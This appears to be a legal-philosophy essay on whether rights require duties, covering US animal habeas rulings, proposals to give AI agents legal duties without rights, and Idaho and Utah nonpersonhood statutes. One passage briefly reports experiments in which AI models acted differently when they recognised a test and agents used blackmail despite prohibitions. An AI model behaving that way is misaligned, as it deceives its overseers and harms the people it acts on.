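On Kurki's view, a baby can be a legal person even though she lacks responsibility. Liebman explains the puzzle that led Kurki to this view. If a legal person is anything with rights or duties, the will theory makes it hard to explain why infants are persons, and the interest theory seems to make animals persons, since cruelty laws protect their interests. Yet courts treat infants as persons and generally refuse to treat animals as persons. Kurki avoids the puzzle by treating personhood as a cluster of elements, which separates holding a right from being a person. An infant has enough of the passive elements to be a person, whereas an animal has a few protections but too little of the cluster. The boundary is vague, and groups can cross it gradually, as women did in many countries when they gained one legal capacity after another.

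The table below applies the two theories, and the view that a decree is enough, to an infant, the Whanganui River and the Los Cedros forest.

| | Will theory | Interest theory | A decree is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | No rights, unless a guardian's control counts | Rights without duties of conduct, though she may have liabilities | Rights without duties of conduct, though she may have liabilities |
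| River (Whanganui) | No rights, unless Te Pou Tupua's control counts | No rights, unless something can have interests without feelings | Rights, along with duties and liabilities that Te Pou Tupua handles |
| Ecosystem (Los Cedros) | No rights, because anyone can sue but nobody can waive the duty | No rights, unless something can have interests without feelings | Rights without any duties or liabilities |

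## Courts that make duties a condition of rights

Some American judges have made reciprocity a legal rule in cases that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, brought for captive chimpanzees and elephants. In each case the group asked for habeas corpus, the remedy against unlawful detention that Ana Burbano sought for Estrellita in Ecuador. No American court has granted it to an animal, but the judges gave different reasons for refusing, and only some of those reasons concern duties.

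### Tommy the chimpanzee

Tommy's owners kept the chimpanzee on their property in Gloversville, New York. The Nonhuman Rights Project did not allege that the owners were breaking any law on keeping wild animals. It submitted expert statements that chimpanzees are self-aware and direct their own behaviour, and it asked the judges to widen the meaning of "person" so that Tommy could have a right to liberty. In December 2014 five appeal judges unanimously refused.

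Peters (2014), the presiding judge, wrote the opinion in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*. She accepted that habeas corpus is a flexible remedy, so the lack of an earlier case about an animal did not settle the matter. She mainly argued that society gives its members rights in exchange for their agreement, express or implied, to accept responsibilities. She added that legal definitions of a person mention duties as well as rights. She concluded that because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or be held legally accountable for what they do, it would be inappropriate to give them legal rights that humans have, such as the right to liberty. In her view, companies and cities can be persons because they bear duties in exchange for their rights.

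The definitions Peters cited, from Gray and Salmond, support her less than they seem to, because neither writer required a person to have both rights and duties. She took Salmond's sentence from a law dictionary, which had printed "rights and duties" where he wrote "rights or duties".

Peters also wrote that courts have always recognised the "correlative" rights and duties of legal persons. But correlativity implies only that if Tommy has a right to liberty, his owners have a duty to let him go, not that Tommy must have duties himself.

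In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Wise, the lawyer who argued Tommy's case, called the duty condition unprecedented. It still bound lower courts. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, a New York trial judge had to follow the ruling on Tommy in 2015 when considering a petition for Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees at a university in Stony Brook.

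### Later rulings on elephants and chimpanzees

In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. R.W. Commerford and Sons, Inc* (2019), the Connecticut Appellate Court followed Peters closely. It held that three elephants, Beulah, Minnie and Karen, had no standing because they were not persons. Connecticut's constitution describes itself as a "social compact", and the judges thought an elephant could not take on the responsibilities such a compact requires. They also relied on the word "person" in the state's habeas statute and on the absence of any precedent. The same court rejected a second petition in May 2020, as Simpson (2020) reported in *Habeas Corpus Petition For Elephant Strikes Out Again*.

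The judges' own summary of social compact theory weakens their argument. They describe people as born with natural rights and giving up some liberties when they agree to be governed. A person would then have rights before she owed the community anything, and she would take on duties in exchange for the government's protection rather than for the rights themselves.

In 2022 New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, a habeas corpus petition on behalf of Happy, an elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. Chief Judge DiFiore's opinion in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* relied mainly on the ground that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans". She mentioned duties only in support, writing that legal personhood is "often connected" with the capacity to assume them. She also feared what granting the petition would do to farming, medical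 research and pet ownership.

Another of her reasons was that the group wanted to move Happy to a sanctuary, not set her free. A baby raises the same difficulty, since a judge who frees a baby from unlawful custody has to hand the baby to another adult.

Judge Wilson, dissenting, said it did not matter whether an elephant is a person or can bear responsibilities. He pointed out that judges had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people when the law treated them as property, and to help women and children when they had no legal existence of their own. He therefore thought a court should ask whether Happy's confinement was unjust. Judge Rivera also dissented and, according to DiFiore, based the right to liberty on autonomy. DiFiore found the comparison with enslaved people "odious" and objected that neither dissenter offered a workable test for deciding which species qualify.

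In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), a case about five elephants, the Colorado Supreme Court based its decision on the word "person" in the state's habeas statute. It read the word as limited to human beings, although Colorado's general definition also covers companies and other legal entities. The court mentioned duties only when it summarised the Connecticut case.

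A Michigan court also raised the duty condition that October. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, Ackerman (2025) held for a unanimous panel that seven chimpanzees at a roadside zoo were not persons. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he wrote that the common law treats animals as property and that only the state's Supreme Court could change this. He added that he would have refused to change it anyway, because chimpanzees cannot give up part of their natural liberty in exchange for membership of a community with laws.

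The Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* in July 2026. Welch (2026) dissented, repeating three philosophers' argument that no classical social contract theorist had derived basic rights from an ability to bear duties. The Nonhuman Rights Project filed its *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) in August.

| Opinion | Main ground for refusing | Part played by duties |
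|---|---|---|
| Peters, New York, 2014 | Chimpanzees cannot bear duties | Decisive |
| Connecticut Appellate Court, 2019 | Elephants are not persons, so they have no standing | A main reason, alongside statute and precedent |
| DiFiore, New York, 2022 | Habeas corpus protects human beings | A supporting reason |
| Colorado Supreme Court, 2025 | The statute says "person" | None, apart from a summary of the Connecticut case |
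| Ackerman, Michigan, 2025 | The common law treats animals as property | A reason not to change the common law |

### The infant objection

Tommy's case came back to New York's highest court in 2018, together with that of another chimpanzee, Kiko. The judges declined to hear an appeal. Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, agreed with this result, since he would probably have rejected the petitions as repeats of earlier ones, but he attacked the duty condition. His objection can be set out as follows:

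1. A being can have the right to liberty that habeas corpus protects only if it can bear legal duties.
2. Infants cannot bear legal duties.
3. Therefore infants cannot have this right.
4. But infants do have it, because courts accept habeas petitions on their behalf.
5. Therefore the condition in step 1 is false.

For step 4, Fahey cited an 1875 New York case about an infant and a 1996 case about a parent with dementia. Because the second case concerns an adult, the objection does not depend on the fact that children grow up. Welch made the same argument in Michigan about people who cannot make decisions because of age or infirmity.

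Step 2 is not quite true as stated, since infants can owe taxes and inherited debts, which a guardian pays for them. But if owing such debts were enough to meet the condition, Tommy could meet it as soon as the law let him own property and gave him a guardian to pay his bills. Peters wrote about holding a being accountable for its actions, which requires duties of conduct, and a newborn has none.

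A will theorist could reject step 4 and say that infants have no rights. None of these judges did, and Peters said that nothing in her decision limited the rights of humans. A judge who wants to keep the duty condition must therefore change step 1.

The Nonhuman Rights Project also argued, in a brief for Kiko, that chimpanzees can bear duties and that the judges in Tommy's case had no proper basis for assuming otherwise. If so, Tommy met the condition, and his case did not need the infant objection.

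### Humans who bear duties collectively

Peters anticipated this objection in a footnote. She conceded that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but replied that human beings "collectively" have a unique ability to bear legal responsibility. This changes the condition, because a being that cannot bear duties itself now meets it by belonging to a group whose members generally can. DiFiore adopted the same reply in Happy's case, writing that animals cannot meet legal obligations "individually nor collectively".

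The reply depends on which group one chooses. A newborn belongs to the human species, but also to the group of newborns, none of whom can obey a law. Tommy's species has no laws, but he was also a primate, as are humans, who make laws.

The idea that society gives rights in exchange for a promise to accept responsibilities does not explain why species is the relevant group. A baby has promised nothing, and her neighbours' promises are not hers. If her parents can promise on her behalf, the staff of a sanctuary could do the same for Tommy.

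The law professor Richard Cupp, whose articles Peters cited, gives a fuller version of this argument. He bases personhood on belonging to a human community in which most members can accept legal duties, which Liebman classes as a species-based social contract theory. One practical advantage is that judges need not decide whether a particular infant or disabled adult is intelligent enough to have rights. DiFiore pointed out that nobody could apply an intelligence test for rights to humans.

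This is a good reason to give every human being the right to liberty without a test, but it doesn't justify withholding the right from everyone else, because a state could also grant it to some chimpanzees.

### Rights that depend on the kind of being

A second New York appeal court, ruling against Tommy and Kiko in 2017, answered the objection by saying that infants and comatose people are "still human beings, members of the human community". On this view, a baby has rights because of the kind of being she is. DiFiore's main reason is similar, and the Colorado judges quoted it with approval.

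Fahey replied that this amounts to saying that a chimpanzee is not human. He was right that the duty condition no longer affects who has rights. Suppose one chimpanzee could understand and obey laws. She would satisfy the condition in step 1, but under the 2017 court's reply she would still have no right to liberty, because she would still be a chimpanzee. The collective reply would also exclude her, because other chimpanzees could not do the same. Both replies preserve the infant's rights by making an individual's own ability to bear duties irrelevant.

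A natural-law version of the reply ties rights to duties again by holding that human beings are by nature creatures that take on responsibilities, even if age or injury prevents some of them from doing so. Unlike the appeal to infants' future duties, this would cover the man with the permanent brain injury. However, it assumes that there is a fixed human nature on which rights can rest, which a group of philosophers who supported Tommy and Kiko denied. Its defenders also have to explain why the nature of a being's species matters more than what that being can itself enjoy or suffer.

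### What the replies imply for companies and rivers

A company meets Peters's condition, because courts hold it responsible for what it does. But a company is not human, so a judge who limits rights to humans has to explain why companies have any. DiFiore answered that companies are legal constructs through which humans act. She added that companies have no liberty right that habeas corpus could protect, since nobody can hold a company in custody.

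A company can own property and sue, but it has no right to liberty, even though it has legal duties. The law evidently grants some rights separately from others. This fits Fahey's suggestion that judges should stop asking whether a chimpanzee is a "person" and ask only whether it has the particular right its lawyers claim.

In a memorandum in the Connecticut litigation, the Nonhuman Rights Project (2018) cited the Whanganui River and Te Urewera, the New Zealand forest, as proof that legal persons need not be human. These examples are awkward support for the rights of an animal that has no duties, because the statute it quoted for Te Urewera includes "duties, and liabilities".

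If the duties that Te Pou Tupua performs for the Whanganui are enough, the river meets Peters's condition, and a chimpanzee with a guardian and a fund could too. If only duties of conduct count, neither the river nor any infant meets it. Under the collective reply, infants would meet the condition but the river still would not, because no river can obey a rule. The Los Cedros forest in Ecuador has no duties of any sort, so it fails every version of the condition.

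A judge who limits rights to human beings could still accept the Whanganui River's legal personhood as a means of protecting people. The Connecticut judges wrote in a footnote that legal entities are "formed and governed for the benefit of human beings". This describes a company well but the Whanganui less well, since nobody formed the river and the people who act for it must act in its interests.

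The American judges were deciding how far they themselves should extend the old remedy of habeas corpus, and in New York, Connecticut and Colorado they told the Nonhuman Rights Project to take its case to the legislature. Their rulings limit only what those courts will do without a statute, so they do not count against severability or show that New Zealand's or Ecuador's laws are mistaken.

### The duty condition applied to AI

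In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, the American lawyer Ehrett (2026) cites the chimpanzee rulings to argue against legal personhood for AI. He would prefer that courts treat AI systems as tools and apply the ordinary law on defective products. If courts think AI is more like an animal, he wants them to reason as the New York judges did about the chimpanzee Tommy, because it is "profoundly unclear" how an AI system could bear legal duties and suffer consequences for breaking them.

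Ehrett asks whether a court would have to order a company to retire a model as a kind of death penalty, or to retrain it as a corrective sentence. He also doubts that anyone could say whether the chatbot a customer talked to was responsible, or the underlying model, which runs across many data centres. In a note he excludes rivers, because their personhood is only a way of giving them special protection and does not suggest that they can act intentionally.

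His argument combines the problem of obeying a law with the problem of enforcing it. AI agents, unlike chimpanzees, can read statutes, and O'Keefe and his co-authors want developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. The comparison with Tommy is therefore weak evidence that AI agents can't obey the law. Enforcement is a more serious difficulty, but a legislature could reduce it by defining which system bears the duty and who must shut it down after a breach.

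Suppose a legislature forbade AI agents to commit fraud and required the suspension of any agent that did. A court could no longer easily say that AI systems are incapable of bearing legal duties, because the legislature would just have imposed one. A lawyer arguing for AI rights could then quote Peters's reasoning that companies are persons because they bear duties in exchange for rights. If rights are given in exchange for duties, an agent that fulfills its duties seems to have some claim to rights. A statute meant only to control AI would thus have weakened Ehrett's barrier.

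Even if an AI agent had duties, courts could still deny it rights. Peters held that a being that cannot bear duties cannot have the right to liberty, but it does not follow that every being with duties must have it. Courts could also follow DiFiore and limit the right to humans, whatever duties an AI agent had. Ehrett also endorses Cupp's idea of a human community, which supports his position better than doubts about whether AI can bear duties. But he warns that the chimpanzees' defeat does not guarantee the same result for AI, which has far more money behind it.

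If a court accepted the infant objection and dropped the duty condition, it could no longer refuse rights to an AI system on the ground that the system cannot bear duties. Supporters of AI rights would still have to offer a positive reason for them, such as evidence that the system has interests of its own.

An agent's duties would not be a reason to give it rights. They seemed to be one only because Peters had described rights as something people receive in exchange for accepting duties, but an infant has rights without giving anything in exchange. Fahey distinguished a moral agent, who can choose to do what morality requires, from a moral patient, whom others can wrong. His argument required only that an infant can be a patient without being an agent. An AI system might be the reverse, able to follow rules but with no interests that anyone could harm.

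The example of infants refutes only reciprocity. Someone could still defend the converse claim without relying on exchange, for example by arguing that it is unfair to punish anything that has no right to defend itself in court. That would need a separate argument, probably about whether an AI system can be treated unfairly at all, and the animal cases do not contain one.

People who want AI agents to have duties but no rights may therefore find the ruling on Tommy a risky precedent. It counts against AI personhood only while AI systems have no duties. Once they had some, its language about rights being exchanged for duties would help the case for AI personhood.

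## From rights without duties to duties without rights

In the chimpanzee cases, Judge Fahey used infants to argue against making duties a condition of rights. O'Keefe and colleagues instead cite children to support their proposal that the law recognise AI agents that owe duties but have no rights. They begin with entities that seem to have rights but no duties.

### The argument for severability

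Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. The law protects some entities while imposing fewer duties on them than on competent adults.
2. Rights and duties are therefore severable.
3. If one entity can have rights without duties, another can have duties without rights.
4. An AI agent that can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour to it can owe legal duties, even if the law recognises no interests of its own.

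Besides children and environmental features, their examples for step 1 are people who are comatose or have severe brain damage, human foetuses, future generations and corpses. Lawmakers want to protect something about each, such as its welfare, dignity or usefulness to others. But each has little or no ability to reason about others' rights and change its behaviour accordingly.

Step 1 is weaker than the argument needs. An entity that owes fewer duties may still owe some, and a law can protect something without giving it rights. A statute could, for instance, protect a wetland because it filters a town's drinking water. For environmental features, the authors cite an article about the Whanganui River, which has duties and liabilities under its statute as well as rights. The river fits their wording because it owes less than an adult does, but it is not an example of rights without duties.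 The Los Cedros forest in Ecuador would have been a better choice.

Step 4 has become easier to accept as AI has improved. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its later model o3 earned several A+ grades. Knowing the law doesn't mean obeying it, but a cow or a river can't do either.

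### Four combinations of rights and duties

Step 3 is the doubtful one. An entity may have rights only, duties only, both or neither. In the table, duties include liabilities.

| | Owes duties | Owes no duties |
|---|---|---|
| Has rights | An ordinary adult, a company, the Whanganui River, an infant with a taxable flat | The Los Cedros forest, an infant who owns nothing |
| Has no rights | The proposed AI legal actor | A rock, an AI agent under current law |

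If only duties of conduct counted, the river and both infants would belong in the top-right box. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that AI is legally property, with no rights or duties, so AI agents are in the bottom-right box for now.

If reciprocity were true, the top-right box (rights without duties) would be empty. A single infant is enough to refute it, at least for duties of conduct. If the converse were true, the bottom-left box (duties without rights) would be empty, but examples from the top row can't show whether it is, because they all have rights. Similarly, many American citizens, such as children, cannot vote in federal elections, but it does not follow that noncitizens can. Rights might be possible without duties even if duties were impossible without rights.

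Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, describe most legal systems as recognising only two of the four combinations of rights and duties. Subjects of the law hold both, and objects hold neither. In their view, the river fits this scheme because the legal person is an organisation of human beings with rights and duties concerning the river, which itself remains an object. If they are right, the river does not show that rights can be held without duties, or duties without rights. Infants fit the scheme less well, since a newborn is plainly a subject but has no duties she could perform.

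The infant can still support step 3 indirectly. She has rights because she has interests, and she lacks duties of conduct because she cannot follow rules. This suggests that rights and duties depend on different facts about an entity. If so, something that could follow rules but had no interests could have duties without rights. Correlativity does not rule this out. The argument then needs an actual entity that can follow rules but has no interests.

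### Past examples of duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that there are few examples of legal duties without rights. In footnote 163 they name only one from history, enslaved people, and they stress that slavery is not a model for AI. The example shows that lawmakers can impose duties on people while denying them rights, but it is not evidence that doing so can be just.

The authors also suggest that they know of no later example because human beings are the only natural entities that respond to legal reasoning, and since abolition the law has recognised that all of them should have rights. Philosophers usually make a similar assumption about morality. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some beings can be wronged without having responsibilities, but people normally assume that anything with responsibilities can also be wronged. Until recently there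 was no reason to question this, since every known being that could follow a law also had interests.

Shipping offers a less troubling example. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can divide up as it finds useful. They point out that when a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, the victim can sue the ship itself, and a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. They contrast the ship, which has obligations to others, with the Whanganui River, to which others have obligations.

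A ship has no rights, but it fits poorly in the bottom-left box because it has at most a liability. Its crew steers it, so it cannot keep or break a rule. O'Keefe and colleagues think that suits against ships concern the legal relations between people and the ship. Ships are therefore a poor precedent for an AI agent with duties of conduct, though they show that a court can collect money from something that owns nothing.

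### Why an AI might have no rights

Infants and rivers lack duties of conduct because they cannot understand a rule and act on it. This cannot explain why an AI agent would lack rights, since the proposal assumes that it can understand rules. The most natural explanation is that an AI has no interests, so nothing anyone does can be good or bad for it.

It is easier to check whether something can obey the law than whether anything matters to it. A newborn clearly cannot obey a tax law. One can test whether an AI agent refuses an illegal order, though it may behave differently outside the test. But there is no agreed test for whether anything matters to the agent.

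Wrongly withholding duties also harms different parties than wrongly withholding rights. If a judge wrongly excuses a child who could have been more careful, the child benefits and the injured person bears the loss. But if a legislature wrongly decides that AI agents have no interests, the agents themselves bear the loss, and without rights they cannot challenge the decision. Withholding rights therefore requires better evidence than withholding duties.

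#### Intentions and interests

O'Keefe and colleagues' account of how an AI could break the law makes it harder to say that AI has no interests. Many crimes require intent, and critics object that AI systems have no mental states. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may consist largely of a plan, or of a disposition to do what furthers some end. Developers arguably try to train such dispositions into their systems.

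On Feinberg's account, though, interests come from wants and aims, together with at least rudimentary beliefs. If a prosecutor proved that an agent planned to deceive a customer to get her money, that proof would also be some evidence that the agent has aims.

*Artificial Persons* (2026) surveys several philosophers who think an AI could have moral standing without being conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, for example, argue that, on leading theories of well-being and of the mind, some AI systems may have well-being without consciousness. Ladak concludes that sufficiently complex preferences and goals may be enough for moral standing. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses an imagined AI called Antony, who might deserve moral consideration because of his agency or his desires, even if he lacks the capacity for consciousness.

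Kurki would disagree, because he thinks only sentient beings can be wronged. On his view, an agent could plan a fraud in detail and still have no stake in whether it succeeds. O'Keefe and colleagues could also avoid the question. They suggest that courts might attribute intentions to AI agents for practical purposes, whatever is going on inside them, or that legislators might write a separate criminal code for AI in which some offences have no mental element. An agent could then break the law without anyone having to accept that it wants anything.

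Although Brensing writes for the AGI Rights Project, his *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) supports the separation by arguing that moral status and the ability to act in law are logically independent. Animals may have moral status without legal agency, while companies have legal agency without moral status. A company owes duties even though nothing matters to the company itself, only to the people involved. But it also has rights, which it needs to do business, so it does not belong in the bottom-left box.

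#### An AI with interests

Suppose researchers found good evidence that an AI agent suffers when users torment it. A legislature could still impose duties on the agent and refuse it any rights, so severability would still hold as a thesis about what the law can do. But the refusal would lose its main justification. On Raz's definition, the agent has a right if its well-being is a good enough reason to place other people under a duty, and the well-being of an agent that can suffer might be a good enough reason.

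The agent's duties would not have to change. A legislature could ban tormenting it and still forbid it to commit fraud. The agent would then have at least one right as well as duties, but not necessarily the right to vote or own a house. O'Keefe and colleagues say in another footnote that they do not rule out AI interests that deserve legal protection, and their proposal does not depend on whether AI agents become legal persons. Because rights and duties are severable, an agent can have duties without rights, but that is no reason to refuse rights to an agent that has a good claim to them.

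In footnote 163, the authors also ask whether withholding rights indefinitely is possible "as a matter of sociology", a worry they credit to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Whether or not AI has interests, people may be strongly tempted to give AI agents rights once the agents are important in the economy and in social life. Infants and rivers are little help in judging how likely this is. Infants remain without duties because imposing duties of conduct on them would achieve nothing, whereas giving rights to AI agents could do a good deal for the agents or for the people who profit from them.

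### The rights that duties may require

Liebman gives a more practical objection in a footnote. He thinks civil and criminal duties for AI would probably require some rights as well. An AI that had to pay damages would need a right to own property, and one that faced criminal charges might need a right to due process.

Suppose an AI agent cheats a customer out of $200,000 and a court orders it to repay her. If the agent has no property, she can't recover any money from it. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, makes the same point about self-driving cars. If a car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, but this would be "an empty formality" if the car had no property. Hadfield and Koh, whom Brensing quotes, therefore think that AI agents with legal personhood would need assets in their own name that a court could seize.

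The Whanganui River received its liabilities together with land and a $30 million fund. Some of its creditors could still go unpaid, because Te Pou Tupua is not allowed to sell the riverbed. A legislature that wanted AI agents to pay their own debts would therefore have to let them own property and ensure that creditors could collect from it. These agents would then have rights, since ownership includes claim-rights against other people.

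Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could instead treat an agent like a ship and seize its software. The agent would not need property rights, but the seizure might not raise much money because a developer, unlike a shipowner, can often replace what was seized with a copy at almost no cost.

#### A fair hearing

Participants at the 2025 workshop raised a similar objection about procedure. They doubted that a court could fairly decide whether an AI agent had broken the law unless the agent had some rights, such as a right to a lawyer, a right to appeal and rights that could support a defence. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues write that this "seems correct", but add that AI agents might still need far fewer rights than most legal persons.

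This is a significant concession, since O'Keefe argued in 2025 that the law can coherently give an entity duties and no rights. That may still be true, because an arrangement can be coherent but work badly. But the practical proposal is now closer to duties with a few rights than to duties alone.

Not all of these would have to be the agent's claim-rights. Suppose a bank hires an AI agent to test its security, and a prosecutor later accuses the agent of breaking into the bank's computers. The agent needs a defence based on the bank's consent. In Hohfeld's terms this is only a privilege, so it gives the agent no claim against anyone.

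Giving the agent a lawyer might not mean it has a right to one either. Judges sometimes appoint a lawyer to defend a legal position that neither party wants to argue, because they want to hear the arguments for it before deciding. They could do the same in a case against an AI to reach an accurate result. Its developer would also have a reason to pay for a good defence if a conviction meant withdrawing a valuable product. But if the hearing is held out of fairness to the agent, the agent must have something to lose, which again raises the question of whether it has interests.

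### Enforcing an agent's duties through other people

An AI agent has little need for property if other people pay for what it does. Because people design these agents, the law can require designers to build agents that obey it. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore do not expect to control agents mainly by fining them.

The authors consider duties for anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent. A developer might have to take reasonable care that its agents follow the law. A company that deployed an agent that was not law-following might be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it had not been careless. The authors want agents to pass a test before they are used for some government work. A court could also let people cancel contracts that a lawless agent tricked them into signing. The customer who lost $200,000 could then sue the company that deployed the agent, even though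 the agent itself owned nothing.

Under this arrangement the agent would have duties of conduct, and people and companies would carry the liabilities. This is almost the reverse of the Whanganui's position, since the river has liabilities but no duties of conduct. Liebman's point about property applies to an entity that must pay its own debts, as the river must, but it is much weaker against a duty that someone else backs with money.

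O'Keefe responds to the objection that the agent's duty is unnecessary and the law should simply regulate the people. The response relies on the rule that employers must pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, which applies only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist despite driving with proper care, the driver has not been negligent, so the employer is not liable under this rule. Some scholars want to apply the same rule to AI agents and the people they work for. A court would first have to find that the agent had committed a legal wrong, which is simpler if the agent had a duty. Legislators could get the same result by asking what a human employee should have done, though O'Keefe has doubts about that legal fiction.

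### Spain's entities without legal personality

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that the law already contains something close to O'Keefe's legal actor. Spanish law recognises *entidades sin personalidad jurídica* (entities without legal personality), including investment and pension funds, the community of owners in a block of flats, and an estate that no heir has yet accepted. Such an entity can have its own tax number and pool of assets, and can be sued or fined in its own name.

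For example, if a loose tile falls from a block of flats in Madrid and injures a pedestrian, she can sue the community of owners rather than each owner separately, even though the community is not a legal person. The community can pay her from the fees it collects.

Hernandez Delgado proposes adding AI agents to this category. Each agent would have a tax number, a developer or administrator to represent it, and a separate pool of money, such as a deposit set aside from its computing budget, from which a court could collect fines and damages. An agent would need approval before it could operate, just as Spanish investment funds need approval from the securities regulator, and a major retraining could trigger a new review. If the agent kept trying to break the law, the regulator could revoke its licence to use computing power. She finds a similar model in Britain's authorised unit trusts, investment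 funds that have no legal personality but operate under a manager, a trustee and a financial regulator.

This is good evidence that a country can impose duties on something without calling it a legal person, but weaker evidence that something can have duties without rights. A community of owners can sue an owner who does not pay the fees, so it has at least some of the powers that usually go with rights. Under Gray's definition, it would be a legal person whatever Spanish law called it. The flat owners, who repair the roof and pay the fines, also have full rights themselves. The community therefore does not show that something could follow a law by itself without having any rights.

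The Spanish model is more useful as an answer to the problem of property. An investment fund's assets belong to its investors, but the fund's creditors can still collect from them. A developer could likewise set money aside for claims against an AI agent without giving the agent ownership of it. Strictly speaking, the developer would then be paying the agent's debts from the developer's own property, but that is unlikely to matter to an injured customer.

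Forming a company around an AI would instead create an entity with both rights and duties, which would belong in the top-left box with other companies. Brensing proposes that AI systems work through operating companies inside a holding company that people control. Alexander and colleagues note that the AI system itself would still be an object with no rights and could not legally control the company formed in its name. This arrangement might be enough to provide someone to sue, but it would not place any duty on the AI.

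### Agents that disobey or have no owner

Enforcing duties through design works only if developers can build agents that reliably obey. Hernandez Delgado considers the legal part of the proposal feasible but doubts the technical part. She cites experiments in which AI models recognised they were being tested and adjusted their behaviour, and others in which agents used blackmail despite explicit prohibitions. An agent that passes a test of lawfulness might therefore still break the law in use.

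If design is not enough, a legislature might want to give agents a reason to obey, which is difficult when they have nothing to gain. Hernandez Delgado describes a draft proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil that would reward an AI without giving it rights. In an enforceable contract, a customer would promise trusted human intermediaries a benefit if the AI did its work properly. The intermediaries would promise to pass the benefit on to the AI in whatever form it asked for, but the AI could not enforce that promise. Researchers have already tried something similar on a small scale. According to Alexander and colleagues, Greenblatt and Fish offered Anthropic's model Claude incentives and donated money to a charity it chose.

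The AI's position in such a scheme depends on whether it trusts people who could break their promise without legal consequences. O'Keefe and colleagues report that some participants at the workshop would instead give AI agents secure property rights, so that agents with goals of their own would gain more from trade than from conflict. These rights would be meant to make AI behave well, and would not depend on whether it could suffer.

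Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no developer or user available to pay. They suggest giving such an agent a form of personhood so that it can be held responsible itself.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes preventing this situation instead. Every obligation would attach to an existing legal person, and nobody could register an agent whose ownership was unclear. An agent that lost its owner would lose its authority to act once its digital credentials expired or it had gone too long without checking in. The systems it tried to use would then refuse it. The agent would need neither rights nor duties for this to work. The proposal leaves open whether the law should eventually recognise an ownerless agent as a person, and its rules could attach duties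 directly to AI agents if legislators later chose to recognise them.

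## Laws that refuse personhood to rivers and AI together

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. The first lawmakers to do this were mostly worried about rivers, trees and farm animals, and they put AI on the same list. These laws forbid recognising the listed entities as legal persons, and Liebman calls them nonpersonhood statutes. Some lawyers, following Gray, count anything with a legal duty as a person. On that view, a nonpersonhood statute might prevent a state from giving AI agents duties as well as rights.

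### Idaho

In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican in Idaho's House of Representatives, introduced a bill to deny personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. According to Liebman's account of the committee hearings, Nichols told her colleagues that groups were using personhood to stop people from using natural resources, and later that the farming industry had brought the issue to her. When a colleague asked whether this was causing problems in Idaho, she said it was not, but called her bill "proactive".

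She gave three examples from other states. She said that a tree in Georgia owned itself and a house, that an orangutan had kept her Argentine personhood after moving to Florida, and that a planned brothel in Texas was about to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman found all three wrong. No judge has ruled on the tree's status, an Argentine appeal court had cancelled the ruling on the orangutan's personhood, and nobody in Houston seems to have proposed rights for the robots before the city blocked the business. Only the robot example involved AI, and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

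The first draft could have taken personhood away from both humans and companies, since humans are animals and a company is arguably an inanimate object. Within a week Nichols returned with a new version that added "nonhuman" before "animals" and preserved the status of cities, companies and other entities that Idaho recognised as legal persons before July 2022. Senator Michelle Stennett thought it inconsistent to accept companies as persons and refuse every other nonhuman entity. Nichols answered only that the bill would not interfere with companies.

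The House passed the bill by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5, and the governor signed it on 31 March 2022. Its main provision is that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The law does not define personhood.

### Utah

Walt Brooks, a Republican Utah state representative, introduced a longer bill in January 2024. A constituent had suggested it, and Brooks said he laughed at first. After looking up personhood online, he decided that lawyers and environmentalists were using it as a weapon. He mentioned a river in Brazil, dairy cows, and Happy, the elephant at the Bronx Zoo.

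Utah also had a local dispute over the Great Salt Lake, which is drying up. Activists wanted a law recognising the lake's right to exist, according to a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. A student told the committee about a Utah State University survey in which 60 percent of residents supported a rights of nature approach to protecting the lake. Representative Norm Thurston replied that giving such things a person's rights would create "a whole morass of problems", KSL reported in *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback*. One problem he had in mind was guardianship, and he had a point, since New Zealand's Parliament needed many sections of its statute to settle who acts for the Whanganui River and who pays. None of the arguments Liebman records from the Utah debates was about AI.

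The bill passed the House 58 to 11 and the Senate 19 to 6, and took effect in May 2024. In both states, most Republicans voted in favour and most Democrats against.

Utah Legislature's *Utah Legal Personhood Amendments* (2024) lists eleven kinds of entity that cannot be legal persons:

- artificial intelligence
- inanimate objects
- bodies of water, land and real property (three separate entries)
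- atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather (also separate)
- plants
- nonhuman animals
- any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being, which covers fungi and bacteria

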